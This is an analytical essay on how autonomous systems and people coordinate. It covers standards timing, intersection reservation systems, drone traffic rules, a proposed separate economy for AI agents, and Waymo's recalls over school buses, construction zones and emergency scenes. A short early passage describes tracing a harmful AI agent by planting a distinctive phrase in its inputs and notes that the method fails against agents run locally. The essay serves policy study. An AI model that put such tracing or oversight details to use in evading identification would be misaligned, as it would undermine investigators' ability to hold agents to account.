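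Identity is the easiest of these to specify. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone. An identity system would still need strong privacy protection, because a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Standards for messages can be narrow too. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes a standard that fixes the format and meaning of exchanges but leaves developers free to choose their agents' models and internal logic.

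It may be possible to identify some agents without registering them in advance. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive phrase where a harmful agent will read it, then ask the AI company to search its logs for that phrase. This worked almost perfectly in their tests when the operator wasn't trying to hide. But it can't trace agents that run entirely on their operator's own computers, and it still needs an agreed way for investigators to contact AI companies.

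Even a short command like "stop" requires some agreement about behaviour. An agent must be able to check that the sender has authority, or anyone could halt a fleet. It also needs a rule for conflicting orders, which the pilots at Überlingen lacked. And "stop" can't always mean "stop moving", since a car that halts in a junction creates a new problem.

Minimal standards also do little to prevent agents from clogging a system or choosing incompatible actions. An identity number wouldn't have stopped the two models from moving to opposite sides for an ambulance, though it would help someone find out who was responsible, and a stop command might end the failure sooner. The case for agreeing on these basics early is strong because they are useful under almost any later rules. The case for setting full behavioural standards early is much weaker, since the evidence needed to write them comes partly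 from deployment, and lock-in would preserve a bad official standard just as it preserves a bad private one.

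## The view that standards should follow deployment

People who want to deploy agents before setting standards would let them operate under general law, record what goes wrong, and use that record to write standards. Until then, they would rely on lawsuits, recalls and permits to deal with errors.

Supporters of this view argue that the important failures turn up in use. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California in October 2021, less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. The software had mistaken a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location, an error no committee would have thought to write a rule against in advance. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous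 vehicles* (2026) reports that in Texas in spring 2026, one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into flood water, which led to a recall of about 3,500 vehicles.

A standard written too early may also measure the wrong thing. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, argued this in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). To write a vehicle standard, it needs engineering research, an objective measure of performance and a minimum level to require. Nobody in the United States could yet buy a driverless car, so the regulator had little to measure. It warned that a premature standard could give an unreliable sense of security and hold back better designs. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the federal government was responding to mishaps by drafting rules on how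 driverless cars behave.

California's reporting rules show how a regulator can pick the wrong measure. From 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, when the autonomous mode failed or a test driver had to take over. That count reveals little about a car with nobody in it that stops in a junction and stays there. In April 2026, after more than three years of complaints about blocked streets in San Francisco, the DMV dropped disengagement reports. Companies must now report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. They must also report whether several of their cars stopped at once, a measure of clogging that the 2018 rules lacked.

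### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but too much else depended on cars as they were.

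Both sides of the timing dispute use Collingridge's dilemma. Those who want early standards stress that a technology becomes harder to control over time. Genus and Stirling describe a large literature on "responsible innovation" that cites Collingridge in support of involving the public before the main commitments are made. Those who would deploy first stress that early rules are guesses. The dilemma doesn't favour either side, because it identifies a drawback to each approach without establishing how large either drawback is.

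Collingridge's own advice was to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several options open. He preferred many small units to a few large ones. A city that followed this advice might admit a few small fleets with different designs and expand them in stages.

The philosopher Marvin Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he points out that if nobody can predict a technology's harms, nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility. He also thinks that people are rarely completely ignorant of a technology's effects. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908. Driverless cars seem closer to the electric car, since they are joining a road system whose hazards are well known. Anyone could have foreseen that police would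 sometimes need to stop a car with no driver, though nobody foresaw Pony.ai's rounding error.

### What the car industry wants

Delay also does harm. Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Uber and Volkswagen. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, testimony to the US Senate, Farrah (2026) reported 0.87 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco, against 8.04 for human-driven vehicles on surface streets. Over the 29.88 million miles Waymo drove there between March 2022 and June 2025, the difference comes to about 214 injury crashes. The association values the savings at $71 million.

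The association does want federal rules. Farrah told senators that the association was not seeking "an entirely new regulatory structure", and that recalls and defect investigations would still apply. It asks Congress to make each company keep a "safety case", a detailed record of why the company believes its system is safe. It also wants regulators to confirm that rules on manual controls don't apply to cars with no human driver. Those rules made sense when every car had a driver, but they now hinder new designs.

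The industry wants these rules soon, partly because 26 states have passed their own laws. *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Shepardson) reports that in March 2025 carmakers and technology groups urged the federal government to adopt a national framework quickly. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Farrah also welcomed California's 2026 rules as a "clear, workable path". So the disagreement with those who want early standards is partly about what to standardize. A safety case lets each company explain how its own cars respond to emergency vehicles and staff, but it doesn't give a police officer one signal that works on every brand.

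### Rough consensus and running code

Anthropic and Google released their agent protocols before any standards body had acted, and later placed them with a foundation. Internet engineers have long taken a similar approach, writing working code before settling on a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, and at its 1992 plenary meeting David Clark rejected kings, presidents and voting in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

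In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), rough consensus means that a group can go ahead despite an objection it has properly considered and answered, even if the objector is still unhappy. Running code means that working products count for more than theoretical designs. If an engineer complains that protocol X is a hack and protocol Y is more elegant, the group may still choose X because its members already have a lot of similar code and nobody has tested whether different makers' versions of Y would work together.

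IETF engineers saw limits to relying on running code. Resnick wrote on the IETF's mailing list in 2013 that running code is not "some sort of magical thing", because the group must still decide whether the design is right. Another participant warned in the same discussion that the test is easy to game, since someone can write a barely usable program and then claim to be right because the other side has no program.

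The principle also doesn't fully support the deploy-first view. A few working programs in a laboratory count as running code, so an engineer could insist on prototypes before a standard and still want the standard before wide deployment. Prototypes would show whether two brands of car can exchange messages, but probably not what happens when traffic lights fail for hundreds of cars at once.

### Who gets shut out

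Early standards can also favour whoever takes part in writing them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, accuses some companies of trying to build their business models into IETF standards, and it objects to two projects. One would let publishers use the file that gives bots a site's instructions to say they don't want their pages used for AI, and such preferences could become legally binding in some countries. The other, Web Bot Auth, would let sites identify bots cryptographically.

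EFF accepts that AI bots strain websites and sometimes knock them offline, and it supports protecting sites from overly aggressive bots. But it fears that sites will admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it. That would favor large companies over researchers, archivists and startups, who often could not pay. Sites could also block competitors or critics.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter commits the group to addressing these concerns about the openness of the web and the burden on those who run bots. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) would avoid approved lists by letting a site limit how often a bot makes requests without learning whose bot it is. However, sites could not use this design to audit a bot's behaviour, and they could still require membership of some scheme. If that scheme were paid, it might bring the fees back.

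EFF's complaint is therefore mainly about what the standards would allow. A list that shuts out archivists would be just as harmful if it were adopted in 2030. Waiting doesn't remove the influence of large companies either, since they can set the terms through their products. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI gained their vetoes over the agent foundation's charter after their software was in use.

### Weighing waiting against acting

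Suppose a city can admit a driverless fleet now and write a standard from experience, or write the standard first. Writing it takes 20 months, as California's latest rules did from first draft to final version. The fleet saves $1.8 million a month in crash costs, which is about the average in Farrah's San Francisco figures. The other numbers are invented:

- One bad incident, costing $40 million, will happen early in the fleet's life unless a standard prevents it. A standard written in advance has a 50% chance of doing so.
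- Replacing a wrong standard costs $30 million. A standard written before deployment has a 50% chance of being wrong, and one written afterwards has a 10% chance.

| Expected cost, $ million | Deploy first | Standard first |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost by waiting | 0 | 20 × 1.8 = 36 |
| Bad incident | 40 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Replacing a wrong standard | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| **Total** | **43** | **71** |

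Deploying first is better by $28 million. The monthly benefit would have to fall below $0.4 million to reverse that, and deploying first would still be better even if replacing a standard cost nothing. The cost of the incident is the figure most likely to change the result, because it could most easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the incident would cost more than $96 million, writing the standard first is better. A blocked junction costs far less than that, but a fault that makes a whole fleet drive dangerously on the same day could cost far more.

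The break-even point depends on whether the incident was foreseeable. If an early standard had only a 10% chance of preventing it, the incident would have to cost $480 million to justify waiting for the standard. Waiting therefore makes most sense for failures that are both severe and foreseeable.

The table also assumes that the companies' early designs are cheap to correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the city will have to replace them, at a cost of $100 million because so much has come to depend on them. That adds an expected $50 million to the incident's $40 million, so deploying first would cost $90 million, compared with $71 million for the alternative, even without counting the cost of the later standard.

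### Can errors be corrected later?

This is the weakest part of the case. Croy quotes Collingridge's test, under which a decision is easy to correct only if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it causes is small and can be undone quickly.

California did a poor job of discovering problems. Stalled cars had become common, and some of the stops lasted hours. Yet the DMV knew of them only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. San Francisco's transportation authority thought it knew of only a fraction of the incidents, since most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

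Regulators also depend on companies to be truthful. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the car dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine, Shepardson reports. Fines and lawsuits can punish a company and compensate a victim, but they can't undo the injury.

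The 2018 rules also gave the DMV no penalty short of suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The pedestrian was hurt less than two months later.

Supporters of deploying first can reply that permits are now much easier to narrow. Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a test driver on board. A regulator should be readier to impose a limited restriction than to close a service that makes over a million trips a month. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but left the rest of the service running, after the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. However, this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted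 Waymo's freeway rides in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so the first halt had not led to a lasting fix.

The reply works best for a fleet with one operator who can update its software and a regulator who can restrict it. An open protocol has thousands of independent users and no permit that a regulator could narrow. For example, the Model Context Protocol's flawed way of registering clients remains as a fallback.

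## The view that a coordinator or separate space should keep agents and people apart

A city, regulator or market operator can keep agents and people apart instead of leaving them to coordinate with each other. It can appoint a coordinator that assigns every user a slot, or give agents a space of their own, such as a lane, a band of altitude or a separate market.

One argument for this is that negotiation breaks down when many parties move at machine speed. Twenty cars approaching a junction form 190 pairs, and any pair might have to settle who goes first, whereas a coordinator only has to communicate with each of the 20 cars. People can't join a negotiation that lasts a tenth of a second, so agents might settle matters among themselves and leave people to react. A coordinator can also guarantee people's protection without relying on every agent to respect it, as when an automated system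 keeps radio channels clear for a naval radar. Separation also limits how far a failure can spread, and stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall for the same reason. The weakness is that a coordinator can't assign a slot to someone who never contacts it.

### Reserving a path through a junction

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replace the traffic light with a program called an intersection manager. Cars book a crossing by radio, much as a guest books a hotel room:

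1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time, speed, size, and ability to brake and accelerate.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has reserved those tiles for those moments, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it refuses, and the car asks again later.
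4. The car may enter only at the time and speed in its reservation.

Suppose a car 200 metres from an intersection is travelling at 25 metres per second, so it will arrive in eight seconds, but another car has reserved a tile it needs until 0.2 seconds after that. The first car can pass behind the other by averaging 24.4 metres per second, about 2% slower, whereas a red light would have made it stop.

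Dresner and Stone simulated a junction with three lanes in each direction and only autonomous cars. Average delay reached 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It was never more than a second longer than in an idealised version where cars could drive through each other. In an earlier simulation with one lane each way, the heaviest traffic overwhelmed every traffic light setting they tried, while the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second of delay per car. The simulated cars followed fixed rules, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists.

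A coordinator can also give some users priority. In another version, the manager grants reservations only in lanes with an approaching ambulance or fire engine, so the cars ahead of the emergency vehicle clear the junction and let it through.

These gains may not carry over from one junction to a road network. First-come, first-served reservations give a car from a side street the same priority as one on a main road, which can delay more people than it helps. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016), in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, found two realistic networks where ordinary signals did better. Reservations did much better on downtown Austin's grid, where the crossing roads are more alike.

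### Human drivers at a managed junction

A human driver can't send a reservation request, so *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) keeps traffic lights for people. When a lane has a green light, the intersection manager treats as taken every tile that a car from that lane could use. Autonomous cars can book the remaining tiles even when their own light is red.

Green lights take up much of the junction whether or not anyone is using them. *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) reports that the original design improves little or not at all on ordinary signals when more than 10% of drivers are human. The manager can free space by giving only one lane a green light at a time, but each human driver then has to wait for every other lane's turn. With 5% human drivers, this greatly reduced the average delay, but the human drivers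 waited much longer than average, and in light traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary signal. Dresner and Stone thought the benefit to the other 95% far outweighed these longer waits, but the waits weaken the case for a system that is supposed to protect people.

Sharon and Stone's hybrid design uses sensors to count the cars in each lane. If there are five cars and five reservation requests, all five are autonomous and the manager can let others cross their path. If there are five cars and four requests, it treats one car as human-driven and keeps the path clear. If a request is lost, the manager keeps a path clear unnecessarily, but this doesn't cause a crash. The method works only if human drivers don't change lanes near the junction.

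In simulations, autonomous cars waited less with the hybrid design even when they made up just 1% of traffic, but congestion didn't improve until their share passed 10%. The improvement was modest: at the highest traffic level, with each lane restricted to one direction, 5,314 cars an hour got through with ordinary signals and 5,718, about 8% more, when half were autonomous. With no autonomous cars, letting some lanes serve more than one direction raised the figure from 5,314 to 6,417, or 21%, so a city might do better to change its lane markings first.

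Choosing the settings also gives the coordinator power over who waits. Sharon and Stone advise a city that wants to encourage autonomous cars early on to restrict human drivers' turns as much as possible and give autonomous cars the most freedom. Another option is to auction the slots so that drivers in a hurry can get through sooner. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the questions this raises. An obvious one is whether richer drivers would always go first. Cities already make similar choices when they time traffic lights. A published rule and a right of appeal would make the coordinator's power easier to accept but wouldn't remove it.

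Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found that performance improved until about 60% of cars were connected and autonomous, then levelled off, so the 90% threshold seems specific to one design. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, complain that most research on such junctions leaves out human drivers or relies on simplistic simulations. One physical test, in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), used four autonomous miniature cars and one human-driven one. The system let the human-driven car cross, then resumed assigning priority among the others.

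### When the manager fails

Cars in a managed junction pass so closely that their software has to ignore what would normally look like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone tested the danger by making one car stop suddenly in a junction with six lanes in each direction, then counting the cars that crashed.

| Manager's response | Cars crashed, all autonomous | Cars crashed, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|
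| None | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| Stops granting reservations | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Also warns every car | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The figures in the second column are lower partly because traffic was a third as heavy. The manager also has to detect the crash quickly. When it took five seconds to react, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted immediately but no car received the warning.

Dresner and Stone argue that the system could still be safer overall. If a crash today involves one car and a crash at a managed junction involves 3.2, crashes would have to fall by about 70% to keep the number of cars involved the same. They cite a finding that driver error causes over 95% of accidents. If autonomous cars eliminated those, the remaining 5% would involve 5 × 3.2 = 16 cars for every 100 today. But this estimate leaves out new kinds of crash, such as those caused by a fault in the manager's software.

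They also limit the damage by giving each junction its own manager, so that no single computer controls a whole city's traffic. A car doesn't enter a junction without permission, so if a message is lost, the car waits longer. This rule prevents collisions but could cause congestion, because a power cut that disabled many managers would leave every autonomous car at those junctions waiting for a reply.

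Building a manager at every junction would also be expensive. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) accept that the infrastructure costs too much for some junctions and propose a version with no manager for junctions that now have stop signs.

### Drones that share their flight plans

Drone operators have a coordination system with no central manager. ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard for it, F3548, which covers the companies that provide traffic services to drone operators. ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for Drones* lists its main functions, which work roughly as follows:

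1. Before a flight, the operator's service provider describes the route as a set of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. DroneTalks' *What is an operational intent, and how are they constructed?* calls these 4D volumes.
2. The provider uses a shared discovery service to find other providers' flights in the area and compares plans.
3. If two plans overlap in both space and time, an operator can change the route or delay take-off.
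4. During flights, providers check whether drones are keeping to their plans and share information about any that stray.

Suppose one drone has reserved the air over a park from 12:00 to 12:05 and another wants to cross it from 12:03 to 12:06. The second drone can leave two minutes later, go around the park or fly at a different height.

The size of the blocks determines how many drones can fly. If a flight along a corridor takes ten minutes and the operator reserves the whole corridor for each flight, only six drones an hour can use it. If the operator divides the corridor into five blocks and reserves each for two minutes, a new drone can enter every two minutes, or 30 an hour. But smaller blocks leave less margin for delays from wind or a late departure.

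The providers share the work of detecting conflicts, so one company's failure need not ground everyone, but they all depend on the discovery service to find each other's flights. In July 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, using traffic management services to keep their drones apart. This evidence is more realistic than results from a simulated junction, but both companies had agreed to take part.

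The standard does not settle some questions about power. If the first plan filed always gets priority, a large operator could book the best routes early and hold them. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness among the topics for the next version. A Wing employee co-chaired the working group behind the standard. Wing has useful experience, but it also has a stake in the rules for sharing airspace with its competitors.

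### Aircraft outside the system

A shared flight plan does not keep a drone away from a small plane whose pilot never filed one. This has become the main dispute over the FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would let qualified operators make these flights without case-by-case waivers, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. It could allow many more operators than the seven drone carriers that the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counts.

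Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to yield to drones. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, this requirement would not apply near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) calls the requirement the most contested part of the proposal because it would reverse a basic rule about who gives way.

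The case for the change is that a drone can avoid a plane much more easily if the plane broadcasts its position, and pilots could buy a transmitter. But a pilot without one may not see a small drone in time to yield to it. The rule would also shift the burden of coordination onto people who were flying there first, which shows that an authority able to guarantee people's protection can also withdraw it.

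The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, missed a February 2026 deadline set by President Trump and reopened the question of right of way for public comment. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent a final version for White House review on 10 July. Its contents were not public then. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. Ryan also reports that a congressional watchdog found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

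### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, apply the idea of a separate space to AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their users. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. The more permeable it is, the more easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless someone designs it differently. They have in mind learned systems, mostly built on language models, and nobody has yet tested the proposed design as a whole.

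In one version, every user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and uses it to bid for shared resources such as computing time. If two agents want the same holiday room, one can give way in return for a payment and spend it on something its user cares about more. The goal, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

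Controls on exchanging this currency for ordinary money, perhaps including human approval, would limit the spread of a crash. If people and companies hold $10 million of it and it becomes worthless, they lose at most $10 million, provided nobody has borrowed against it. Automated overseers would monitor the market for fraud and sudden instability. A second automated layer could freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would review only the most difficult or serious cases.

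A currency barrier doesn't contain every kind of failure, though. If a hotel takes most of its bookings through the agent market, an outage there will leave it with empty rooms whatever the currency. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless and that separation becomes harder as more of the economy moves into the agent market.

Equal budgets alone wouldn't make the market fair either. A more capable agent may bid better with the same money, and the auction leaves out the preferences of people who have no agent or don't want one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that people outside the market would need additional mechanisms, but they don't specify any.

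They are also cautious about central control, citing a traffic model in which a planner that directly controlled most vehicles could not both satisfy each participant's self-interest and withstand competition. This is one reason they prefer markets with central oversight to a coordinator that makes every allocation.

A separate economy would need its own identity system, transaction records, currency exchange and overseers, much of which would duplicate what banks and regulators already provide. No single company can keep it separate, because agents and merchants can still deal in ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials, such as a university's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. An organiser could realistically enrol everyone in such a trial, which the FAA cannot do with private pilots.

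## Can driverless cars read the signals people use on the road?

Driverless cars have to read the signals that road crews, police officers and school bus drivers already give, because nobody can enrol all of these people in a coordination system. The view that agents can simply follow people's existing rules depends on the cars reading these signals well. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, whose driving software relies heavily on machine learning.

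### School buses

In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. A driver who sees this realizes a child may run across the road, so she waits until the lights go off and the sign folds away.

In September 2025 some Waymo cars began to stop or slow for school buses and then drive on while the buses' signals were still out. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car waiting at a school bus could be classed as blocking it and move off to let it through.

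The car had therefore detected the bus and started to yield, but it wrongly put a sensible rule about not blocking buses ahead of a more important one about children. Flashing lights make this mistake more likely because the correct response depends on which vehicle is using them. Drivers pull aside for an ambulance coming up behind them, but they stay where they are for a school bus.

The rule about not blocking buses already existed, but the trouble started only after an update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A fleet can lose a convention because of a change to something else, whereas a person who has learned to stop for school buses rarely forgets. A fleet can also recover quickly, as Waymo's did after the company found the cause in October and corrected every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

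### Emergency scenes

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo in Austin got stuck making a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting on Sixth Street. It blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims, and police eventually had to move the car, according to an opinion column in the Dallas Express. A human driver who saw the ambulance would know to get out of its way by any safe route, and if she got stuck, an officer could tell her which way to back up. It isn't clear whether the Waymo failed to detect the ambulance or detected it but couldn't move out of the way.

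The incident was one of many. On 8 July the head of the federal road safety regulator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He said cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. A person who sees flares in her lane assumes there is a hazard beyond them, even if she can't see one yet.

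Morrison insisted that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", the engineers' term for rare situations at the limits of what a system must handle. He wanted developers to put this problem first, rather than leave it for later as they might reasonably do with an edge case, and called them to meetings by the end of the month. The letter is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it doesn't show how often because he gave no figures. The regulator had also started work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

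### Closed freeway lanes

Drivers stay on their side of a row of cones until it ends, even if the gaps are wide enough for a car, because they infer that people may be working on the other side.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger whose car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

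Waymo paused freeway rides again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. It told the regulator that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. New software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above those other hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Every affected car had the software by 29 June. Waymo said it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but press reports, including Holt (2026), *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, put the start in late July.

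The entries started again within months. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Potter dates a three-car entry on US Route 101 near Burlingame to 5 November. If this was the same event, one of the dates is wrong. The order matters because an entry after the update would mean that another correction had fallen short.

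These entries came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three at Burlingame. Shared software makes such clusters likely, because a row of cones that might mislead only a few human drivers could mislead every Waymo that arrives until somebody intervenes.

### The traffic break

California police use a traffic break to clear debris or a crash from a freeway. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, which holds drivers back and opens a gap in the traffic ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by the first traffic break after moving to the state. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the police car because it was swerving with its lights on.

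In a video that Potter describes, however, the Waymo that met a traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer closed the gap, and the car moved back into line. Its hesitation suggests that it had detected the patrol cars without recognising that it must not pass them. If it had got through, it could have driven onto a stretch of road that workers thought was empty.

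On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, because they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department's main reason was the repeated entries into construction zones, but a spokesman said the traffic break had also contributed, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

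To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The rides had not resumed by 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). It quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins as pointing out that the industry had expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns.

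### Hand signals

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The closed-lane recall covered more than 4,400 cars, according to Wilkins. Hogan writes that Waymo's cars struggled with the hand-directed junctions. At such a junction, a driver has to infer that a police officer's gestures outrank the traffic lights and work out which driver the officer is waving at, often from where the officer is looking.

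A car that recognised every gesture would still face some difficulties. Hogan asks what it should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer at all. The detour might also lead onto a freeway that the car isn't allowed to use. California's order makes that more likely, and the car would then have conflicting instructions from two authorities, as the pilots did at Überlingen. A human driver could wind down the window and explain the problem.

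### Fewer crashes and more obstruction

Waymo's cars still injure people far less often than human drivers do. The peer-reviewed study behind the British government's figure of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers in the same areas, which they estimated from police crash records and traffic data. They adjusted the human rate for the places where Waymo's cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. Potter reports that Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury.

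Serious crashes are rare, so those percentages depend on few events. The figures for injuries of all kinds are more reliable. Farrah's San Francisco figures imply about 26 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 240 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's count could easily have been ten higher or lower by chance, but that is small compared with the difference. The human rate is an estimate, and the analysis comes from the company and its trade association, but only a huge error could account for the whole ninefold difference.

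We can't learn much about freeways from either set of figures, because both end before Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. They also leave out indirect harm that involves no crash, such as a patient dying because a stationary car held up an ambulance.

A driverless car can have few crashes and still obstruct people often. It can avoid collisions by detecting where things are and predicting where they are likely to move, but to fit in with people it must also interpret what those things mean. A car that treats cones only as small obstacles can steer between them into a closed lane. Waymo says that the three cars on US Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so the incident is good evidence that they could avoid obstacles but failed to interpret what they meant.

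Stopping whenever it is unsure can also make a car less likely to crash but more likely to block the road, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. Caution doesn't explain the construction zone incidents, though, because those cars drove in at speed.

How much more the cars obstruct than human drivers do is hard to say, because nobody has agreed what to divide the incidents by. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters:

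| | Driverless cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 10 million |
| Emergency scenes encountered | 400 | 1,000 |
| Scenes blocked | 4 | 10 |
| Average length of each blockage | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| **Blockages per million miles** | **4** | **1** |
| **Blockages per 100 scenes** | **1** | **1** |
| **Minutes lost per 100 scenes** | **5** | **0.25** |

Driverless cars are four times as bad as human-driven cars per mile, but only because they work in districts with more emergencies. They are no worse per emergency scene, but they take up 20 times as much of emergency crews' time because an officer can't shout at a driver to move. The time lost is the measure that matters most to someone waiting for an ambulance.

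The available data don't allow any of these calculations. California's new reports on stalled driverless cars have no counterpart for human drivers, some of whom also block ambulances. In its June recall report, Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones but not how many closures its cars had handled correctly. Before the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board did consider how often human drivers pass buses illegally, which is the right kind of comparison.

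### Perception, judgement or missing communication

Failures of perception fit most easily with the conformity view. If the cars don't recognise cones or flares, better sensors and more training examples should solve the problem without a new protocol. The Phoenix entries fit this explanation, since Waymo reported that the cars hadn't recognised the ramp closure signs.

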